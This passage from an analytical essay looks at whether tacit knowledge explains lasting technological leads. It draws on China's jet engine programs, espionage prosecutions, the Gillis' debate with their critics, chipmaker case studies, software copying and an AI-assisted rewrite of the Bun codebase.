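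The WS-10 seems to have improved through better materials, stricter quality control and a long production run, but no one can tell from the public record how much each contributed. The imported engines gave its designers a target, but producing an engine that pilots could rely on took more than 20 years of further work.

### What the spies were after

Saunders and Wiseman predicted in 2011 that China would rely more on espionage for aviation technology that it could neither buy nor develop. Two American prosecutions show what people acting for China were trying to get.

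Xu Yanjun was an officer of China's Ministry of State Security. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* describes how Xu and his colleagues invited employees of foreign aviation companies to China, often to give a talk at a university, and paid their travel costs and a stipend. While the ministry took the guests to dinner, Xu's team hacked or copied the computers in the guests' hotel rooms.

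At GE Aviation, Xu targeted the composite fan module, which the department says no other company has been able to duplicate. The fan is at the cold front end of the engine, so even a complete success would have revealed nothing about the hot section. After a GE employee gave a talk in China in 2017, the FBI took over his correspondence with Xu. In January 2018 Xu asked for system specifications and details of the design process, and the FBI, with GE's cooperation, let him have a two-page document. Xu then asked for a list of the files on the employee's work computer. Belgian police arrested him that April when he came to meet the employee. A jury convicted him of conspiracy and attempted theft in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison in November 2022.

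Xu had more success with a French engine maker, recruiting insiders at its plant in China. In 2013 one of them planted malware on a visiting French employee's computer to get into the company's network in France. The department does not say what, if anything, the ministry obtained there.

The other case involved Zheng Xiaoqing, who worked at GE Power from 2008 to 2018 and specialised in turbine seals, which limit how much gas leaks past the spinning parts. Prosecutors accused him of sending a business partner in China design models, engineering drawings and material specifications for GE's gas and steam turbines, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former GE Engineer and Chinese Businessman Charged with Economic Espionage*. They named the Shenyang Aeroengine Research Institute, which designed the WS-10, among the intended beneficiaries. A jury convicted Zheng of conspiracy to commit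 economic espionage in 2022, and he received a two-year sentence in January 2023, according to the department's *Former GE Power Engineer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Economic Espionage*.

Holderness and colleagues say that China has not managed to use such stolen information to build up its engine industry. They quote David Markov of the Institute for Defense Analyses, who says many Chinese engineers and production managers lack the know-how that comes from apprenticeships and decades of specialised experience. This is plausible, but the main evidence offered is that Chinese engines remain behind, which could have other causes. Nobody outside China has traced how engineers there used a stolen file. Court cases are also a biased sample, because they cover only the spies who were caught.

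The Soviet Union's experience suggests that theft can speed up weapons development considerably. In 1985 the CIA estimated that stolen Western technology shortened Soviet weapons research by up to two years for projects at an advanced stage and up to five for those recently begun. The estimate, cited by Cheung and colleagues, covers weapons of all kinds, and the CIA had an interest in stressing the threat. If the savings for engines were similar, stolen documents could save a Chinese designer several years but still leave decades of testing and production.

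### The long wait for the WS-15

China began developing the WS-15, a more powerful engine for its J-20 stealth fighter, in the late 1990s. The J-20 entered service long before the WS-15 was ready, so it first flew with versions of the AL-31. The South China Morning Post reported that the WS-15 failed its trials in 2019, and that Russia refused to sell more AL-31s unless China also bought Russian fighters. The air force turned to an improved WS-10.

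A WS-15 first flew on a J-20 in 2022, according to Liu Daxiang, a Chinese engine expert. In 2023, observers reported a prototype with two WS-15s. The more advanced J-20A, which many people expected to use the WS-15, appeared at a military parade in September 2025. But on 4 December 2026, when two J-20As from an operational air force unit flew in a rehearsal for the Zhuhai air show, both had WS-10s. Newdick (2026), in *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, identified the engines from their nozzles. He suggests that the WS-15 may still need work, or that the air force may consider the latest WS-10 powerful enough. He adds that the number of WS-15s in service is unclear.

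A shortage of machines explains less of this delay than it does in chipmaking. Holderness and colleagues write that Chinese factories make engines on imported machine tools, including the most complex ones, which can tilt and turn a part while cutting it. Those came from Germany, Japan, Italy and probably South Korea, so several governments would have to act together to cut off supply.

In a 2017 report, some Chinese analysts concluded that the industry had fallen behind because it imitated foreign engines instead of gradually building up its own knowledge. Engineers can copy the shape of a part without learning why its designer chose it, which becomes a problem as soon as they want more thrust. But the WS-10 began as a copy and became a success, so copying seems to have been a slow way to learn, though not necessarily a futile one.

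### The CJ-1000A and the C919

China wants to power its C919 airliner with the CJ-1000A engine. According to a South China Morning Post report of 30 November 2026, relayed in *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (于, 2026), the engine has completed most of its certification tests, many of them on ground rigs or in chambers that simulate high altitude. People in the industry expect China's aviation regulator to approve it in 2027 or 2028.

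Approval of the engine won't be enough to put it into service. Changing the engine on a certified airliner counts as a major design change, so the manufacturer will have to show again that the structural loads are safe, that air flows properly over the wing and that the engine works with the flight controls. The regulator also has to check that the factory can make every engine to the same standard. airliners.de's *Auf Luftfahrtschau in Zhuhai wird Neues zum C919-Triebwerk erwartet* (2026) cites industry analysts who expect service to begin between 2028 and 2030 at the earliest. The original target was 2020.

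China has already certified one modern civil engine of its own, the AES100. This turboshaft in the 1,000-kilowatt class holds both type and production certificates, according to Global Times' *China’s homegrown AES100 engine completes first flight test using domestically produced SAF* (2026). So the regulator and the manufacturer have been through certification together, though for a much smaller engine that turns rotors.

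For now, the C919 depends on the Leap-1C, which contains a great deal of American technology. During the trade dispute of 2025, the Trump administration suspended exports of aircraft engines to China, including the Leap-1C, and later allowed them again. Difficulty getting American export permits for engines and other systems has contributed to slow deliveries of the C919.

The suspension strengthened the case for a Chinese engine, even one worse than the Leap. Wang Jian, a former chief engineer at China Southern Airlines' base in Zhuhai, told the South China Morning Post that the aim is to secure China's own supply and give airlines a choice, not to replace imported engines completely. He said a domestic engine matters far beyond its commercial use. The state could require its airlines to buy the CJ-1000A, and they would presumably bear the cost if the engine burned more fuel or needed more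 repairs.

### How good are the engines?

The available figures come from different years and vary greatly in quality. Several are targets or old estimates.

| Measure | Chinese engine | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running time before major work, 2010 report | WS-10A: 30 hours | AL-31 (Russian): 400 hours |
| Engine life, 2018 report | WS-10: 1,500 hours, up from 800 | No figure given |
| Engine life, estimate from about 2022 | Chinese engines: at best a quarter of the Western figure | Western engines |
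| Maximum thrust, fighter engine already in wide use | WS-10: about 32,000 lb (2021 report) | F119, in the F-22 since 2005: 35,000 lb class |
| Maximum thrust, newer fighter engine | WS-15: at least 36,000 lb in prototypes (2009 report), with a goal of 40,000 lb | F135, in the F-35 since 2015: about 43,000 lb |
| Thrust, airliner engine | CJ-1000A: target of 13.5 tonnes, or about 29,800 lb (2026 report) | Leap-1C, in service on the C919 since 2023: about 30,000 lb |
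| Fuel use, airliner engine | CJ-1000A: target of 7% less than the Leap-1C (2026 report) | Leap-1C |

The widely quoted claim that Chinese engines last at most a quarter as long as Western ones comes from Holderness and colleagues, whose most recent information on the WS-15 dates from 2022. They don't specify which engines they mean, or whether they mean total life or time between overhauls. The WS-10 has changed too much for the figure to be reliable for engines made in 2026.

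The CJ-1000A's target of burning 7% less fuel than the Leap also calls for caution, because meeting it would be a remarkable result for a company's first large airliner engine. Engineers can save fuel by running the turbine hotter, but hotter blades wear out sooner, so a fuel figure means little without a durability figure. Airlines won't have either figure from normal service until the engine has been flying passengers for some time.

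There is a good case that China has closed most of the gap in fighter engines. In 2011, Saunders and Wiseman judged China about two decades behind the best at developing and producing fighters and other complex aerospace systems. A year earlier, the WS-10A had a reported life of 30 hours. Since then, the WS-10 has replaced Russian engines in most newly built Chinese fighters, though many older ones still use them. Its thrust is not far below that of the F-22's engine, and Chinese observers say it is safer, more reliable and longer-lasting than the AL-31.

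Li (2026), in *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A*, quotes the military commentator Wang Mingliang, who says that domestic engines let the J-20 cruise at supersonic speed and give China more control over its supply. Another commentator, Song Zhongping, says the aircraft marks the air force's shift from following the leading powers to taking a leading position itself. Both were speaking to Chinese state media, but outsiders can see the number of J-20s growing, and an air force that builds so many stealth fighters around a domestic engine must have some confidence in it.

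That case rests mostly on thrust and the number of aircraft, which don't show how durable the engines are. China does not publish how often its engines fail or how many hours they run before their blades need replacing. An air force can hide poor durability, at least in peacetime, by keeping spare engines and changing them often. The AL-31 is also an old standard, dating from the 1980s. The J-20As at Zhuhai did not have the engine that should match the newest American ones.

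Even complete success with fighter engines would leave the airliner problem unsolved, because airliners fly far more hours a year. An engine with a life of 1,500 hours would last seven and a half years in a fighter that flies 200 hours a year, but only six months in an airliner that flies 3,000.

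## How much of the lead was tacit knowledge

Chinese chip and engine makers have usually lacked several things at once, so we can't tell from their history alone which one held them back. The engineers behind the WS-10, for example, were short of experience, data from engines in service and, for long periods, money. We can learn more from cases in which a follower had nearly everything it needed, provided we decide beforehand what we would expect to see from each possible cause.

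| Possible main cause | What we would expect to see |
| --- | --- |
| Tacit knowledge | Followers with drawings and machines still struggle, but improve quickly once experienced people teach them |
| Denied machines | Followers advance normally until they need the missing machine, then slow down |
| Production volume | The biggest producers lead, and followers improve once they have a secure market |
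| A moving frontier | Followers improve but stay the same number of years behind, except where the leaders slow down |
| Certification and customer trust | Followers do well with captive buyers, such as an air force, but sell little to customers who can choose |
| Weak incentives in state firms | Private followers outperform state-backed ones with similar equipment |

More than one of these can be true of the same company. Tacit knowledge is the hardest to test because nobody can observe it directly. Analysts tend to infer it from whatever part of a lag they can't otherwise explain, so they can easily overestimate it.

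### The case that know-how can't be stolen

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying a leader's weapons has become much harder since the early twentieth century. Political scientists had often assumed that a rising power could copy these weapons for less than the leader had paid to develop them, and that hacking and global trade had made copying even easier.

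The argument starts from complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 has 5.6 million. Any component may interfere with another, and the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of parts. An aircraft with 300 parts has about 45,000 pairs, while one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. Engineers have to find the minority of pairs in which one part does affect the other.

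A copier therefore needs laboratories, test equipment, skilled workers and earlier experience to use foreign knowledge. Economists call this absorptive capacity. A century ago much of it came from civilian industry. Rolls-Royce, for example, was delivering an excellent aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. Gilli and Gilli argue that modern weapons need skills and equipment that civilian factories rarely have.

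They also argue that organisations now hold the know-how, because it is too much for any one person. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first stealth fighter, and more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. Even Kelly Johnson, one of the most admired aircraft designers, thought the F-117 would never fly. It flew only because others had spent more than twenty years developing computerised flight control. A defector from such a project can bring only a fraction of what the team knows.

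Gilli and Gilli conclude that theft yields little. Chinese hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including designs of stealth fighters, and China also obtained an F-117 that crashed in Serbia. Mauro Gilli says in an interview (Gady 2019, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*) that stolen designs may be out of date or leave out how to make a material. He lists small errors that can cause disaster, such as impurities in a turbine blade, cooling holes of slightly the wrong diameter, or too much chloroform in the water that rinses a new weld.

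These premises make a good case that copying is hard, but a weaker one that tacit knowledge is the reason. A limit on chloroform, for example, is easy to write down. In another of the examples, the Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but had no milling machines accurate enough to produce them. It later bought suitable machines from the Japanese company Toshiba Machine, in breach of Western export controls, and American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines. If the officials were right, the Soviet Union had mainly lacked the machines rather than tacit knowledge.

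### Battleships and stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli test their theory by comparing Germany before the First World War with modern China. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, whose speed and heavy guns made every older battleship obsolete. Germany had only a little over a decade of experience building its own warships. The head of its navy, Alfred von Tirpitz, had obstructed turbine research, and the navy ignored intelligence about the British design.

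Germany nevertheless caught up in three to five years. By 1911 even German companies without foreign partners were making modern turbines. Six inches of armour from the German steelmaker Krupp protected a ship about as well as eight inches of British armour. At Jutland in 1916, the British and German fleets hit their targets with similar shares of their shells.

China had far more help with its J-20 stealth fighter, including foreign partners, imported machinery and the hacked files. It began work in the late 1990s and put the aircraft into service in 2017, taking about as long as the United States had with the F-22. Gilli and Gilli also found that China saved little money. They cite an estimate of $100–120 million for a J-20, compared with $143 million for an F-22, and call this a 14–20% advantage, although those prices imply 16–30%.

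The comparison is clever because money, trade and espionage should all have made China's task easier than Germany's. But the two countries' starting points differed, as well as the complexity of the technology. Germany in 1906 was already one of the world's leading industrial countries, and Krupp was ahead of Britain in armour. China in the late 1990s had only built fighters to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s, though it could assemble newer foreign ones. Given that starting point, China was arguably fast if it took only as long as the United States.

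Germany also had more access to the leader's industry than China did. Tirpitz got a British company to build a turbine factory in Germany, while China faced a Western arms embargo.

### The critics, and how the forecasts turned out

*Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019) continued the argument in the journal that had published the original article. Michael Horowitz had earlier written that specific military technologies are not difficult to copy. In his theory, armed forces have more trouble raising the money for a new technology and reorganising to use it well. If he is right, much of the know-how that matters would be in the air force rather than the aircraft factory. When China displayed copies of American drones, Penn Today's *China's beating the U.S. to market on combat drones* quoted Horowitz as saying that American technical leadership "is not inevitable".

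Mauro Gilli told Gady that some procedures take long experience to master, however determined a government is. He was answering the objection the Gillis heard most often, that a state with enough political will finds a way. He said China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, and its best engine still exploded in ground tests.

Another critic, Robert Farley, pointed out that China was ahead of every country except the United States in stealth. The Gillis answered in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that second place may be worth little, because a few loose fasteners can make an aircraft visible to radar. They added that stealth had spread very slowly, even though a Soviet physicist published the underlying theory in 1962. This is a fair answer about who would win a battle, but Farley's point also matters for explaining leads. Russia and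 several European countries had more experience designing fighters than China, and China passed them at least partly by spending more and persisting.

By December 2026 the Gillis' doubts about China's most advanced fighter engine look justified. The J-20As that flew at Zhuhai had WS-10s, and Jutarnji list's *FOTO Analitičari su ovo dugo čekali* (2026) still calls the switch to the WS-15 the key question. Their doubts about the WS-10 itself look wrong now that it powers most new Chinese fighters. China also built the J-20 in quantity despite its problems. The Strategist's *Rising dragon, slumbering Sam* (2025) cites an assessment of 120 a year, and 19FortyFive's *China Built 300 J-20 Stealth Fighters While America Was Arguing* puts the total above 300 by 2025, whereas the United States built fewer than 200 F-22s.

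Their forecasts about drones did worse. Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, saw no reason to think that a Chinese stealth drone, then a mock-up, would be ready soon. Newdick (2026) reports in *China's Naval Developments Set For The Spotlight At Zhuhai Airshow* that China says a different stealthy drone, the GJ-21, has taken off from a ship and landed back on it. Mauro Gilli also told Gady in 2019 that the debate on drone warfare had almost completely faded away. Since 2022, Russia and Ukraine have both used enormous numbers of drones in their war, many of them cheap and made from commercial parts. The theory concerns complex weapons, and it did little to help Gilli and Gilli foresee what simple ones could do.

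How well China's J-20 fighter hides from radar remains unknown. Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025) argues that China can't check this properly because it has no proven stealth aircraft to test against, whereas the United States still flies retired F-117s for that purpose.

Gilli and Gilli claimed that China could not catch up in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, not that it was bound to fail. Their claim has mostly held for fighters and their engines. But the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Weapons, Technology, and Export Controls* (2023) judged that China had succeeded as a "fast follower" in military technology and now led in several areas, so a country can evidently catch up without a shortcut.

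### Followers with different things missing

Chipmaking offers better comparisons, because several companies could buy the same machines and some had willing teachers.

| Follower | Machines | Source of know-how | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taiwan, 1976 | Could buy them | RCA's documents and training | Good yields within months, on an old process |
| GlobalFoundries, 14 nm | Could buy them | Samsung's licensed process | Volume production in about two years |
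| GlobalFoundries, 7 nm | Could buy them | Its own engineers and IBM's | Quit before production |
| Intel, 10 nm | Could buy them | Its own engineers, then the world leaders | About three years late |
| Samsung, 3 nm | Could buy them | Its own engineers | Early start, poor reported yields |
| CXMT, memory | Could buy most of them | Documents and hired engineers | Memory on sale within about three years |
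| Fujian Jinhua, memory | Lost access in 2018 | A Taiwanese partner, which left in 2018 | Stopped before volume production |
| SMIC, beyond 7 nm | No EUV | Hired engineers | Slower, costlier progress |
| Xi'an, Spey engine | Received them | Rolls-Royce's documents and short courses | Series production after more than 30 years |

Intel's troubles are the hardest to explain by a lack of experience. In 2012 it began selling chips with fin-shaped transistors, more than three years before TSMC's first such chips reached phones. Intel planned its 10 nm process for about 2016 but did not use it for volume production until 2019. By then, chips made with TSMC's 7 nm process, which is about as dense, had been in phones for a year. Intel was about three years behind TSMC on the next generation.

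Intel had money and more experience than anyone else, and could buy every machine, but its plan seems to have been at fault. Intel tried to fit about 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area while combining quadruple patterning with a new metal for the wires and a new position for the electrical contacts. Bob Swan, who became chief executive in 2019, blamed overly aggressive targets. TSMC changed less at a time, making 7 nm chips first without EUV and then with it. Growing orders for phone chips also gave TSMC more to learn from, while Intel mostly made processors for PCs and servers.

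It is safer to say that Intel's experience did not protect it from a bad plan than that Intel lacked some tacit knowledge. Knowing how much to change at once could count as tacit knowledge, but if any success or failure can be explained by whether a company had enough of it, no evidence could count against the theory.

Samsung used EUV in production before TSMC did. It also announced the start of 3 nm production, using a new kind of transistor, in June 2022, about six months before TSMC. Korean newspapers later reported very low yields. The first Samsung phone with a 3 nm Samsung processor went on sale only in the summer of 2025, while Apple had been selling phones with TSMC's 3 nm chips since September 2023. Samsung may have lacked know-how or had too few customers to learn from, and each problem would have made the other worse.

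The American foundry GlobalFoundries shows the difference between receiving a process and developing one. It dropped its own 14 nm design in 2014, licensed Samsung's and was making chips in volume about two years later. For 7 nm, it relied on its own engineers and those who joined when it bought IBM's chip business. It had begun installing EUV machines when it abandoned the project in August 2018, saying it would concentrate on products with a better return. Regardless of what its engineers knew, the company had too few orders to pay for the next process.

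### Taiwan's teachers and China's memory chips

Taiwan's chip industry began with a transfer of this kind. In 1976 a government-backed research institute, ITRI, licensed a process from the American electronics company RCA, which trained about 40 Taiwanese engineers in its plants. ITRI's demonstration factory opened in 1977. By the usual account, it reached yields of about 70% within months, when RCA was getting about 50%. ITRI later spun off UMC and TSMC, and several of the trainees went on to run Taiwanese chip companies.

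The engineers at Xi'an also had a licence, machines and training abroad, but they kept the British advisers out of the factory and built only ten engines. The Taiwanese trainees learned inside working plants, then made wafer after wafer and saw the results within weeks or months. Their task was also easier, because RCA's process was well behind the frontier and watch chips did not have to survive thousands of hours in burning gas. Even with that start, Taiwan needed about four more decades to overtake Intel. A willing teacher can pass on an existing process in a year or two, but the trainees still have to learn to develop the next one.

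China's own memory industry provides the closest thing to a controlled comparison. ChangXin Memory Technologies, or CXMT, began in Hefei in 2016 and was selling DRAM by late 2019. It says that it acquired millions of technical documents from Qimonda, a German memory maker that had gone bankrupt, and it hired engineers from Korean and Taiwanese companies. Fujian Jinhua started at about the same time, also with local government money, and got its technology from UMC. In October 2018 the United States cut Jinhua off from American equipment, accusing it of using secrets stolen from the memory maker Micron. American service engineers left, UMC suspended its help, and the plant stopped before it reached volume production. (UMC later pleaded guilty to trade secret theft, while a judge acquitted Jinhua.)

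Jinhua lost access to machines and to the people teaching it in the same week, so machines alone may not explain the difference between the two companies. Both had state backing, so that can't explain it.

CXMT's third-quarter revenue has since reached 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), seven times as much as a year earlier and more than five times SMIC's (Zhang 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). CXMT's chief executive credits new capacity, better yields and higher prices during a shortage. Output from its three plants can hardly have risen sevenfold in a year, so prices must account for much of the increase.

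CXMT had an easier task because EUV matters less in memory and the frontier there has moved more slowly. Micron made competitive DRAM without EUV until 2025, and each generation of DRAM since about 2016 has shrunk the smallest features by only a nanometre or two. CXMT's success therefore fits the view that leads last because of machines and a moving frontier at least as well as it fits the view that they last because of tacit knowledge. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind that AI processors use, is harder to make, and Zhang lists it among the constraints on China's output of AI chips.

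### Unsayable, or only unrecorded?

Better records would make it easier to copy know-how that people could have written down but didn't. But Gilli and Gilli put most weight on knowledge that people can't write down, and quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen".

One of their own examples suggests the opposite. The United States needed more of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish its nuclear warheads, but it had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and nearly all the experts had left. Making it again took ten years and cost more than $90 million. Scientists at Los Alamos later explained that the original material had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, which the new plant's cleaner process removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so interviewing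 them would not have helped. Yet the missing fact can be written in one sentence, and a chemical analysis of the old ingredients might have revealed it much sooner.

The facts about Intel's cooling hose and the sulphur in turbine alloys were hard to discover but easy to state. Much useful chipmaking knowledge is already written down. In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged ten people over leaks of Samsung's memory technology to CXMT, and said that one former Samsung researcher had copied out hundreds of process steps by hand. Nobody would do that if the steps were useless on paper, although it surely helped that the researcher could explain them.

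Companies often leave such know-how unrecorded because each project is funded to produce its own results, not to help the next team. Records can also be stolen, so a leader has some reason not to make them. A follower has a strong reason to record know-how, and the Shenzhen EUV laboratory seems to be doing this by filming its engineers at work.

Software can take over part of the search for good settings. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, researchers at Lam Research, which makes etching machines, compared engineers with algorithms at finding the right recipe for a simulated etching step as cheaply as possible. Experienced engineers did better at the start, when they had little data, and the algorithms did better at the final fine-tuning. Having an expert begin and an algorithm finish cost half as much as using the expert alone. In this test, experience seemed indispensable only for the rough early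 guess, and the fine adjustment that people associate with craft was easier to automate.

Chipmakers are now trying this on a much larger scale. In October 2025 Samsung said it would use more than 50,000 Nvidia processors to bring AI into its chip plants, from design to quality control. The announcement included no yield figures, so it shows only that Samsung expects the method to work.

The Gillis doubted that such tools would change much. In their 2019 article they wrote that AI could complement human intuition but not replace it, and *Imitation, innovation, disruption* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argued that countries would find it increasingly demanding to use new technologies to get around the old leaders. They were judging the AI of 2019, which was far less capable than today's. Andrea Gilli conceded to Gady that 3D printing might make some components easier to copy, because it puts technical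 details into a file and relies on standard machines. General Electric already prints the tip of the Leap's fuel nozzle, which used to consist of about 20 parts that workers had to join. A thief could steal the file for the tip but would still need good metal powder to print it.

Better records and AI will probably help most in chipmaking, where sensors log nearly every step and results arrive within months. Engine makers also need records from years of airline service, and a newcomer has almost none. AI could increase the Western manufacturers' advantage, since they have more of this data for it to learn from.

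### The share in chips and in engines

SMIC was about five years behind at 7 nm even though it had suitable machines, so the ban on EUV can't be the main cause. A lack of know-how, low volume and a late start must explain most of the lag. Intel and Samsung lost two or three years on processes for which they could buy everything, which gives a rough idea of how long poor skill and planning can delay a well-equipped company. By that crude measure, tacit knowledge might account for up to half of SMIC's lag.

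The lack of EUV machines matters more with each later generation of chips. At 5 nm, SMIC's lag had already grown to at least six years by mid-2026, and matching 3 nm without EUV would be harder still. But the ban works only because almost nobody outside ASML and its suppliers knows how to build one of these machines. If their know-how counts too, tacit knowledge explains much more of China's lag in advanced chips, though most of that knowledge belongs to Dutch and German toolmakers rather than TSMC.

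Tacit knowledge probably made up a larger share of the lead in engines than in chips, because China could import machine tools and no single supplier could block the imports. Even experienced Western companies need about ten years for a new engine or alloy, so a newcomer could hardly have needed less. China took more than twenty years with the WS-10 and about thirty with the Spey. The share is harder to estimate than in chips, because inexperience, neglect and lack of money all contributed to the extra time and no one has separated their effects. For airliner engines, certification and the caution of airlines add several more years.

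Even with expert teachers and every file at Pratt & Whitney, the Chinese engineers would also have needed some of that time to prove that their own engine worked.

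## How software spreads, and where it has not

An engine maker has to prove that each new engine works, but nobody has to prove that a copied program does. The copy matches the original bit for bit, and a computer can confirm this in seconds and make a million more copies for almost nothing. A chip or a turbine blade, by contrast, doesn't contain the instructions for making it. (An open-weight AI model copies as easily as any other file, though the file doesn't include the training recipe.)

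Samuelson and Scotchmer (2002), in *The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering*, point out that manufacturers keep much of their know-how in the factory, while digital products carry more of it to the customer, though in a form that is hard to read. Programmers write source code, with comments that explain what each part is for. Customers usually get only object code, the version for the machine, without the comments. Engineers can turn object code back into something readable, but the work is so slow that companies rarely do it to build a competing program. More often they do it to make their own product work with someone else's. Owning a copy of a program may therefore not teach a company how to write the next version, just as owning jet engines doesn't teach an airline how to design them.

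However, the follower can test its work quickly by giving both programs the same input and comparing the results. At a minute per test, a programmer can try 480 fixes in an eight-hour day, while a fab can try about four a year.

### The IBM PC and Linux

IBM launched its personal computer in August 1981, built mostly from parts that anyone could buy. The main exception was the BIOS, a small program that starts the machine and lets other software use the keyboard, screen and disks. IBM printed the BIOS source code in a manual, so competitors could read it, but copyright stopped them from using it.

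Compaq got round this with a "clean room". One group studied IBM's code and wrote down what each function did. A second group, who had never seen the code, wrote a new program from that description. Compaq announced its compatible computer in November 1982, 15 months after IBM's launch. From 1984, Phoenix sold a clean-room BIOS to any manufacturer that wanted one. Manufacturers could check that their machines were compatible by running popular programs written for IBM's.

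American courts later protected some work of this kind. In 1992 an appeals court let the games company Accolade take apart Sega's programs to find out what Sega's console required, because Accolade had no other way to learn it. In 2000 the same court let Connectix study Sony's code to make software that played PlayStation games on Apple computers.

Linux spread further but took longer. In August 1991 Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, announced it as a hobby project modelled on Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs had begun in 1969. He wrote new code for the kernel, the core of the system, working from published descriptions of how Unix behaved. He relied on a compiler and other tools from the GNU project, which had been rebuilding Unix since 1984. Version 1.0 of Linux came out in March 1994, and since late 2017 Linux has run on all 500 supercomputers on the list of the world's fastest.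 GNU's own kernel never attracted many users, so a good public description of Unix did not guarantee success.

### News leaks from factories too

Manufacturers don't keep their plans secret for long either. In *How Rapidly Does Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 American firms in 13 manufacturing industries. He found that within 12 to 18 months of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process, its rivals generally knew about the decision. Within about a year of the product or process being developed, they generally knew in some detail how it worked.

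A rival that learns about a new product still needs time and money to copy it. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* summarises an earlier study of 48 new products, which found that imitators spent on average about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long. By these averages, a rival that heard about a four-year project 15 months in and started at once would launch less than a month after the innovator.

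Advanced chips and jet engines look less like the average product than like the roughly one-seventh of products that cost at least as much to imitate as to invent. Mansfield often traced the high cost of imitation to know-how that the innovator had gained from related products and that did not appear in patents.

The internet doesn't seem to have made leaks much faster. In a 2014 survey of 423 small and medium-sized Belgian firms that did research, firms reported that important research decisions took about 15 months to leak and that imitations appeared about 19 months after a product's launch (Czarnitzki and Van Criekingen, 2021, *Information Leakage, Imitation, and the Patent System*). Only about a hundred firms gave times, and some found the question hard to answer. Citations suggest that usable knowledge spreads more slowly than news. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons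 and Stephan, 2006) puts the typical lag between firms at 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology.

Software spreads quickly partly because people hear about it sooner, but the bigger reason is that it takes few resources to get from hearing about a product to having one that works.

### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

AI agents have lowered that cost further. Bun is a popular tool for running programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude model to move all 535,496 lines of Bun's code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner is not a neutral source, because he created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought it in 2025.

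Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust. Claude turned the conversation into a written guide, which codified some of what Sumner knew about his own program. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked on the rest at the same time. At least two other copies checked each change for mistakes without seeing the reasoning behind it.

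The most important check, Bun's test suite, already existed. It was written in a third language, so it ran unchanged on both the old version and the new one. On Linux, more than 60,000 tests made over a million separate checks. Sumner adopted the new version once every test passed on all six platforms.

The work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. Willison (2026) found the Rust version inside Anthropic's coding product and concluded that it was already running on millions of devices. The engineer Mitchell Hashimoto, whom Willison quotes, thinks Bun could now move to almost any language in a week or two.

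The tests still missed things, and the new version had 19 known faults that the old one did not, all since fixed. In one, Claude had left in a temporary value that cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects needed. Sumner also had the complete source code and tests. Bun's are public, so a stranger could have used them, but a company rebuilding a competitor's closed program would have had to write its own tests by watching how the program behaved.

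### Chip-design software

Engineers design chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which turns a description of what a chip should do into patterns that a foundry can print. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate the market. TrendForce puts their combined share at 74% for 2024, while *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts it above 85%.

Chip-design (EDA) software is difficult for newcomers partly because it has to predict how circuits will behave once a foundry has made them. A 3 nm process has more than 25,000 design rules, and foundries and EDA companies start preparing the files that describe a new process about two years before production. A newcomer without those files, or measurements from real chips to compare with its predictions, can't tell whether its software is right.

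Customers also have strong reasons to stay with their current design software. A design error that reaches silicon can cost $50–100 million and delay an advanced chip by six to twelve months. TSMC, Samsung and Intel will make a chip only after its design passes checks in Siemens's Calibre program. Cadence's Virtuoso, which is used for analogue circuits, incorporates four decades of users' feedback about problems such as electrical noise.

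Mentor Graphics was the largest EDA company in the late 1980s when it tried to replace all its software at once. The new version came out in 1992, years late, slow and full of bugs, and by then Cadence had overtaken Mentor. Kundojjala and colleagues conclude that nobody can replace an EDA platform by starting from zero. One project from more than thirty years ago is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and the Bun rewrite gives more reason to doubt it. But Mentor was trying to build something new, so it could not simply check the results against its old software.

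The leaders can use AI too. Hsiao (2026), in *Cadence bets on its own chip design AI models*, reports that Cadence now offers models trained on its own design tools, and Synopsys is building one with OpenAI.

Chinese alternatives are advancing from a low base. TrendForce estimates that domestic suppliers met just over 10% of China's needs by 2024, and thinks they have the best prospects in older processes, where they can work with Chinese fabs. In late May 2025 the United States told the three big companies to stop selling to China without a licence, then eased the rules on 3 July, according to TrendForce. The Wire China reports that the short ban helped Chinese developers. Synopsys's revenue in China fell by 22% in its 2025 financial year, excluding a company it had just bought.

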